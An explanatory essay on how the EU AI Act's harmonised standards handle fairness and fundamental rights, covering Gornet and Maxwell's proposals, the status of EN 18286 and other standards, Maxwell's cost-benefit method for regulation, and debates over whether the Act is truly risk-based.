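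One response is to make providers disclose more, which the Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed in 2024 as "ethical disclosure by default". As Gornet and Maxwell describe it, standards would supply the measures, and users, regulators and judges would get enough information to decide whether a system respects rights in their setting. The provider of system A would have to report all four rates. A police force could see the 0.5% and refuse to buy the system, while a company that wanted it for a less serious purpose might accept that rate.

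The two proposals are similar, but they differ on whether providers may choose which fairness measures to publish. If a standard only offers a menu of measures, Gornet and Maxwell expect providers to publish the one that makes their product look best. A required set of measures would prevent this. Article 13 of the Act already requires instructions for deployers to include a system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and a standard could build on this by specifying when it is appropriate.

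Disclosure still works only if someone who reads it has the power and the will to act. A city's procurement office may have both, but an applicant who never sees the instructions can't act on them, and a bank may have little will to act if a biased score doesn't hurt its profits.

The Commission wants stricter standards. Its checklist for reviewing drafts, agreed with CEN and CENELEC, requires clear wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices" and reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. This is a reasonable demand from the body that has to make the law work. If two assessors can reach opposite results on the same system, companies can't plan, and careless ones can look for a lenient assessor. But the demand is hard to reconcile with Gornet and Maxwell's limits, because a standard that lists five measures of fairness and leaves the choice to the provider gives the provider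 wide discretion.

The checklist also says that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. Gornet and Maxwell instead recommend emphasizing procedures, ethics boards and staff skills.

### Could the Commission write the rules itself?

Article 41 lets the Commission issue "common specifications" when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, including when they "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". A provider that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards.

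This would answer part of the objection about legitimacy. The Commission is a public institution that answers to Parliament, and a committee of member states votes on the specifications, so people could at least hold someone responsible for a limit of 2 on the ratio of error rates. At present, the Commission approves harmonised standards but says it may not interfere with their technical content, and the private bodies that decide that content are not accountable to voters. This arrangement works for technical matters such as the strength of a bolt, but it works badly for a definition of fairness.

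Common specifications would not answer the objection from context, because a limit written by the Commission would be as general as one written by CEN and CENELEC, and the Commission isn't a court. Writing them would also require the same technical knowledge, much of which is held by the companies being regulated.

The European Commission has not yet used its power to adopt common specifications. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it was not planning any at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps caused by late standards, and would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

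### Where the standards stand in December 2026

The standards are late. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and a second request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with, among other things, the level of detail in their technical requirements. That October, the standards bodies took what they called exceptional measures to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. They asked that a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

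One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed the process. It is the first published standard written to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

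EN 18286 applies to providers of AI systems in any sector. It concerns how a company works, so it presumably sets no limit on the error rates of its products. The provider of system A could follow an excellent written procedure for finding differences between groups, record the fivefold gap and decide that the gap is acceptable. EN 18286 would give the provider a presumption of conformity only with the quality management requirements in Article 17, so it would still have to show by other means that it meets the requirements on data and accuracy.

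This is close to the kind of standard that Gornet and Maxwell recommended, and it has gained the support of ANEC, a former sceptic that represents consumers in European standardisation. In 2021, ANEC advised that harmonised standards should not define or apply fundamental rights. It helped to draft EN 18286 from the beginning and pushed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. That work is consistent with its earlier advice, because a procedure for handling complaints or checking data doesn't define anyone's rights.

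The harder standards, on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, are still under development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. So is prEN 18283, on bias, whose title refers to "concepts, measures and requirements". Gornet and Maxwell would welcome the concepts and measures, but they would object to the requirements if these included a numerical limit or a compulsory definition of fairness. Until the Commission approves a standard on bias, no provider can use one to claim a presumption that it has dealt with bias properly.

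The same list includes a published standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The Commission never asked for one, which supports Gornet and Maxwell's remark that standards bodies are free to go beyond its requests.

### Standards for one use at a time

The 2024 article warned that standards committees would make choices about values that aren't theirs to make. In her thesis, Gornet expects a different failure. From her study of the standards and her interviews, she concludes that the committees avoid these choices by keeping the standards general. Principles from ethics charters, of which she analysed 436, went into the Act and reappear in the standards with little added. She thought that the planned "AI trustworthiness framework", which she calls the main standard for compliance, might largely repeat existing legal and ethical requirements. The drafts on logging, transparency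 and human oversight are now its three parts.

She attributes much of this to the Act's breadth. The same standard has to cover a hiring tool, a border gate and a system that marks exams, so it can't include much detail about any of them. She proposes separate standards for particular uses, with requirements specific to the technology and context.

Her proposal partly answers the objection from context. A committee that wrote only for automatic border gates would know what happens after a false match and which photographs the system processes, so it could specify a test that resembles the real setting. The proposal is harder to reconcile with the 2024 article, in which she and Maxwell wrote that a standard should not specify which definition of fairness to apply to a given use. A standard for a single use could respect that limit by specifying the test and which figures a provider must report,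 without setting an acceptable result. If it also set that result, the objection about legitimacy would be stronger than before, because a private committee would be deciding how often a border gate or a police search may make errors for each group.

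## Weighing the costs and benefits of regulation

Anyone who decides how often a border gate may make mistakes has to weigh the harm from those mistakes against the cost of preventing them. Maxwell proposed a method for such decisions in his 2017 book, *Smart(er) Internet Regulation Through Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The book is about harmful online content, such as pirated films, illegal gambling and images of child abuse. It came out four years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so applying its method to the Act takes some adaptation.

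Governments often fight such content by making internet companies act against it, for example by having a search engine hide a site or an internet provider block it. In *Presenting the variables of the cost-benefit equation* (2017), an early chapter of the book, Maxwell defines the net benefit of such a measure as its benefits for society minus its direct and indirect costs. Direct costs include filtering equipment and a regulator's staff. Indirect costs, which Maxwell complains that governments generally ignore, include harm to privacy, free expression and innovation.

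Perfect enforcement is therefore rarely the right goal. Suppose that blocking 95% of pirated films costs €10 million a year and blocking 99% costs €40 million. If each percentage point is worth €5 million, the last four points are worth €20 million but cost €30 million, so the government should stop at 95%. Stricter enforcement also raises indirect costs. A filter strict enough to catch every image of child abuse would probably also block medical textbooks and works of art.

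### The five steps

Maxwell sets out the method in *A methodology for assessing regulatory options* (2017). The first step is a questionnaire for the officials who propose a measure. They describe the content and the harm it does, say how they would recognise success, and list the companies that could act, starting with those whose action would be least intrusive. They look at what other countries do, which rights are at stake, and whether existing laws or self-regulation could solve the problem. They also consider whether users might get around the measure, for instance with encryption.

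The second step is the cost-benefit analysis, which compares each option with a baseline. Maxwell stresses that the baseline is a projection, not the situation today. Suppose piracy costs film makers €800 million a year, but those losses would fall to €500 million anyway as viewers move to legal streaming. If a new law would reduce them to €300 million, its benefit is €200 million, not the full €500 million drop from today's losses.

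Officials also have to show that the measure would cause the benefit. Maxwell sees a strong link between blocking images of child abuse and fewer people stumbling on them, but only a weak link between blocking and fewer children being abused. Blocking could even backfire if offenders moved to places where they are harder for the police to catch.

Third, the government publishes the questionnaire and the analysis for public comment, then revises them. Fourth, an independent body reviews the result, because officials whose minister has already chosen a measure tend to shape the analysis to support it. Maxwell models this step on the White House office that reviews US federal regulations and on the European Commission's review of national telecoms rules. Fifth, the government checks periodically whether the measure works, and changes or removes it if it doesn't.

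### Three ways to fight piracy

Maxwell illustrates the second step with three measures against online copyright infringement. With deep packet inspection, internet providers look inside their customers' traffic to find pirated works. With DNS blocking, they put a false address for a pirate site in the directory that browsers use to find it. Graduated response means fining people who keep downloading illegally after warnings. Maxwell made up the amounts for illustration. They are in millions of euros a year, compared with the baseline.

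| | Deep packet inspection | DNS blocking | Fines after warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Direct costs | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Net benefit in money | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Harm to information access | low | medium | low |
| Harm to privacy | extremely high | low | medium to high |
| Harm to net neutrality | high | high | none |

Net neutrality is the principle that networks carry traffic without interfering with its content. Fines for illegal downloads don't interfere with traffic, but they require someone to link downloads to named subscribers, which harms privacy. DNS blocking doesn't require tracking anyone, but it can also block legal material on the same site.

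Fines and deep packet inspection have the same net monetary benefit and do the same harm to information access, but deep packet inspection does more harm to privacy and net neutrality. Fines are therefore the better option whatever weights people give to these harms, and no one has to put a monetary value on privacy to rule out deep packet inspection.

The other two options can't be ranked this way. DNS blocking is €300 million better in money and also better for privacy, while fines are better for information access and net neutrality. Maxwell suggests treating privacy and free expression as roughly equal in value, as European courts do, so that those two differences cancel out. The question is then whether the harm to net neutrality is worth more than €300 million a year. That is still a political choice, but at least a legislator can see what it is. (The cancelling is generous to fines,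 since the gap on privacy is wider than the gap on information access.)

After comparing the options, Maxwell applies constraints. One eliminates any option that does "extremely high" harm to a fundamental right, however large its benefits. Another eliminates options with more than one "high" harm to rights or net neutrality. Deep packet inspection fails the first constraint, though in this example it had already lost the comparison. If its direct costs were only €50 million, its net benefit would be €450 million, the highest of the three options, but the constraint would still eliminate it.

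That gives a lot of power to whoever assigns the labels. Maxwell suggests that the Commission could publish guidance, for instance that deep packet inspection normally does "high" or "extremely high" harm to privacy. But the difference between those two labels can decide whether an option is rejected.

### Four criticisms, and a price for rights

Maxwell raises four criticisms of his own method in the book's last chapter, *Strengths and weaknesses of the proposed methodology and areas for future research* (2017). The first is that cost-benefit analysis interferes with democratic debate about values. He replies that it only informs the debate, and that a parliament can still choose an option that scores badly. He concedes that politicians have little reason to accept a system that constrains them, though they may like one that constrains independent regulators.

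The second criticism is the conflict of interest that the independent review is meant to address. Maxwell thinks review would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, and that the method would work best where parliament has left the choice of measure to an independent regulator.

Third, the analysis is expensive, complicated and easy to dispute. He points to telecoms regulation, where Commission guidelines gave national regulators simplifying assumptions that they could depart from with good reason. He expects each round of assessments to be easier than the last. But he admits the method is too complex for government agencies to use easily and needs simplifying.

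The last criticism is that people shouldn't try to quantify what can't be quantified. Maxwell responds by citing SURVEILLE, an EU-funded project that scored police surveillance technologies from 1 to 10 for usefulness and from 1 to 16 for intrusion into rights. An ethical assessment then gave each one a green, yellow or red light. He thinks an imperfect standard method is better than none.

He also suggests putting a price on harms to rights, using the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this value from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay €10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay €1 million to prevent one expected death. Maxwell cites a value of €1 million recommended by the Commission and a US estimate of $7 million. He proposes that four years in prison might be roughly equivalent to losing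 four years of life, and torture to losing a whole life or more. Researchers could then work down from these to harms to privacy and free expression.

If €1 million stands for 40 years of life, each year is worth €25,000 and four years in prison cost €100,000. An intrusion on privacy as bad as losing one day of life would cost about €68 per person, or €68 million if it affected a million people. The US figure would make these amounts about seven times higher, before currency conversion. The result therefore depends heavily on the value placed on a life, which has nothing to do with privacy, and on someone's guess about how many days of life an intrusion is worth.

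Maxwell offers this as an idea for research. He adds that the constraints would still apply, and that the prices would not bind courts when they decide whether a measure violates a right. The prices would only help officials compare options consistently.

### How much should an AI system explain?

A year before the Commission proposed the Act, Maxwell and eight colleagues at Télécom Paris applied cost-benefit reasoning to AI. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch et al., 2020) argues that an explanation of an AI system's output is socially useful only if its total benefits exceed its costs. The benefits grow with the harm the system could do. Investigators of a fatal car crash, for example, need a detailed explanation, while a viewer who wonders why Netflix recommended a series can do without one.

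They list seven costs: designing the explanation, losing accuracy, keeping logs, revealing trade secrets, conflicting with aims such as security, tying the decision-maker to the same rule in future, and slowing innovation. As in Maxwell's book, which they cite, costs that can't be expressed in money can be rated low, medium or high.

One of their examples is money laundering. By the estimates they cite, criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP, and authorities seize less than 1% of them. Requiring banks to use a fully explainable model would leave more of this crime undetected if an opaque model were better at detecting it. It is less clear how often banks face this choice, since the paper relies on a finance industry report for the claim that explainability hinders them. According to the paper, the conflict between accuracy and explanation should ease as the technology improves.

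Another example is the automatic border gate. Data protection law discourages the operator from storing information about why the gate rejected someone. This protects travellers' privacy, but a rejected traveller may never get an explanation, and it becomes harder to test whether the gate works less well for people with some skin colours. There are rights on both sides, much as in the piracy example.

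Later work by Maxwell's team suggests a cost that isn't on the list. According to Télécom Paris, the doctoral student Astrid Bertrand tested explanations of life insurance recommendations and found that they can make consumers less vigilant and too trusting of the algorithm. An explanation could harm those consumers even if it cost nothing to produce.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

The 2020 paper also covers who should check a company's judgement about risk. For risky systems, Beaudouin and colleagues describe an approach similar to the safety rules for offshore oil rigs. The operator lists everything that could go wrong, multiplies the severity of each harm by its probability, and adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable. It then has to convince an independent regulator, which can demand improvements. Once the regulator is convinced, the safeguards are binding, and the regulator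 can audit the operator and penalise any departure from them.

The AI Act contains the first half of this. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system must first use design to reduce the risks it has identified, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. These measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall.

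Article 9 doesn't say who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system and, for most uses on the high-risk list, also carries out the conformity assessment. A notified body may disagree if the system needs one, and a market surveillance authority may disagree later. If the provider finds the residual risk unacceptable, it has to reduce it further or keep the system off the market.

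The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, so it can't choose a threshold after seeing the results. But it may choose a lenient threshold at the start. Harmonised standards could narrow that choice, though Gornet and Maxwell don't want them to set acceptable levels of unfairness.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The provider of an exam-marking system can make it more accurate on unusual handwriting but can't do much about a school that gives pupils no way to appeal, so the lack of an appeal presumably falls outside the provider's assessment.

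Article 9 also does not say whether a system's benefits count when judging if its remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly rejects 3% of good applicants, and the loan officers it replaces wrongly rejected 6%. The provider would like to call the remaining 3% acceptable because the alternative was worse. Maxwell's method would require that comparison, but Article 9 neither requires it nor rules it out.

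### The Commission's own assessment

Before proposing the Act, the European Commission compared several options, including a voluntary label, separate laws for each sector, binding rules for high-risk AI, and binding rules for all AI. It chose binding rules for high-risk AI and voluntary codes for other AI. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) contains much of what Maxwell asked for in 2017, though he doesn't seem to have compared the two himself.

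The Commission's baseline is a real projection, which assumes that reforms of other laws would continue and that companies would adopt more voluntary principles. The Commission also warned that forecasts of the AI market might be too optimistic without regulation, because the public could turn against the technology. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police, three months after a forecaster had predicted growth of 14.5% a year. The baseline is vaguer about harm to people. The Commission wrote that violations of rights might increase, but it did not estimate how many there would be after one, two or three years, which Maxwell had recommended doing.

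The estimates of direct costs are more precise. The Commission estimated that the requirements on data, documentation and information would cost at most about €10,000 per system, or €6,000 to €7,000 after subtracting the cost of what companies would do anyway. It put this net cost at 4–5% of the €170,000 that an average system costs to develop (dividing the figures gives closer to 4%). If the requirements applied to all AI in the EU, they would cost about €3 billion in 2025. If only the 5–15% of applications in the high-risk class were covered, the cost would fall to between €100 million and €500 million, plus around €100 million for outside assessments. Human oversight would cost the user of a system another €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

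For the benefits, the Commission cited an estimate that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. The estimate compared this framework with separate national rules, so most of the benefit depends on how much one expects those rules to fragment the market. It also covers ethics rules in general, not the requirements in the Act.

The Act also protects rights by imposing financial costs on companies, so its hard-to-measure effects are mostly benefits, whereas in Maxwell's example they are mostly costs, because blocking websites protects copyright but harms rights such as privacy. For cases like the Act, Maxwell describes a simpler technique from US regulation, which is to calculate the cost per unit of benefit. If a requirement cost €30 million a year and prevented 10,000 wrongful loan refusals, it would cost €3,000 per refusal prevented. His constraint against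 extreme harm to rights would also matter less, because it rules out harmful regulation but not a harmful failure to regulate.

The Commission consulted widely, with more than 1,250 stakeholders commenting on its 2020 White Paper and over 130 comments on an early outline of the assessment, but Maxwell wanted the full analysis open to comment before the review. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which carried out the review, belongs to the Commission and so is less independent than he had in mind. The review still seems to have had some effect, since the positive verdict in the Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* was its second opinion on the draft.

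Parliament and the Council then added duties to the proposal, including the fundamental rights impact assessment and the chapter on general-purpose models. The 2021 cost estimates can't cover these additions. No provider has had to meet the high-risk requirements yet, so there are no results for the periodic review that Maxwell wanted.

### Is the Act really risk-based?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI, but argues that important parts of the Act don't follow it. His main complaint, which is close to Maxwell's concerns, is that the Act deals with the risks of AI systems without weighing their benefits. He contrasts the Act with the EU's law on medical devices, which lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits outweigh it. An opaque diagnostic system might detect more disease than a transparent one, and Ebers finds it unclear whether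 the AI Act allows less transparency in exchange for better detection.

He also objects that legislators drew up the list of high-risk uses through political compromise and with little evidence. He argues that the Act therefore regulates harmless tools on the list too much and risky tools left off it too little. He makes a similar objection to the computing threshold for general-purpose models. By his account, France and Germany successfully lobbied for a threshold high enough to exclude their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

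Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, argues instead that legislators did weigh benefits. In his view, they banned uses whose risks no safeguard could make tolerable, and allowed high-risk uses because the benefits outweigh the risks under proper controls. He interprets Article 9 through the safety-regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A provider must keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, it would have to spend €20,000 to halve a hiring tool's error rate, but probably not €2 million to lower it by another hundredth.

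This is a sensible way to apply Article 9, but the text doesn't clearly state it. The article requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and doesn't mention disproportionate cost. Ebers is right that the medical device law is more explicit. But he overstates the point if he means that benefits have no place in the Act, since, as he acknowledges, the Commission must consider them when it adds a use to the high-risk list. He wants the Commission to weigh benefits separately against the risks, and thinks it could do much of this with its existing powers.

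Maxwell's demand for evidence is harder to meet with a new technology, because good data on harm may arrive only after people have been harmed. De Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Warin (2025), in *Réglementer l'intelligence artificielle sur la base des risques*, draw on law and economics to argue that precaution is crucial against potentially catastrophic AI risks. They also want rules to stay flexible and to combine checks before and after a system is deployed. Precaution is easier to defend for the most powerful general-purpose models than for software that sorts CVs, whose error rates researchers can measure before anyone misses out on a job.

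Ebers also argues that fundamental rights don't fit a scale of risk, because an action either violates a right or doesn't. If so, labels such as "medium" and "high" make no sense for rights, and neither does an acceptable residual risk. This objection would also count against Maxwell, but he took his approach partly from the proportionality test, in which courts consider how seriously a measure interferes with a right and whether a milder one would do. The court's final answer is yes or no, but it compares degrees of harm to get there. A provider has to estimate degrees too, because it must judge its residual risk before it sells the system, usually with no such ruling to go by.
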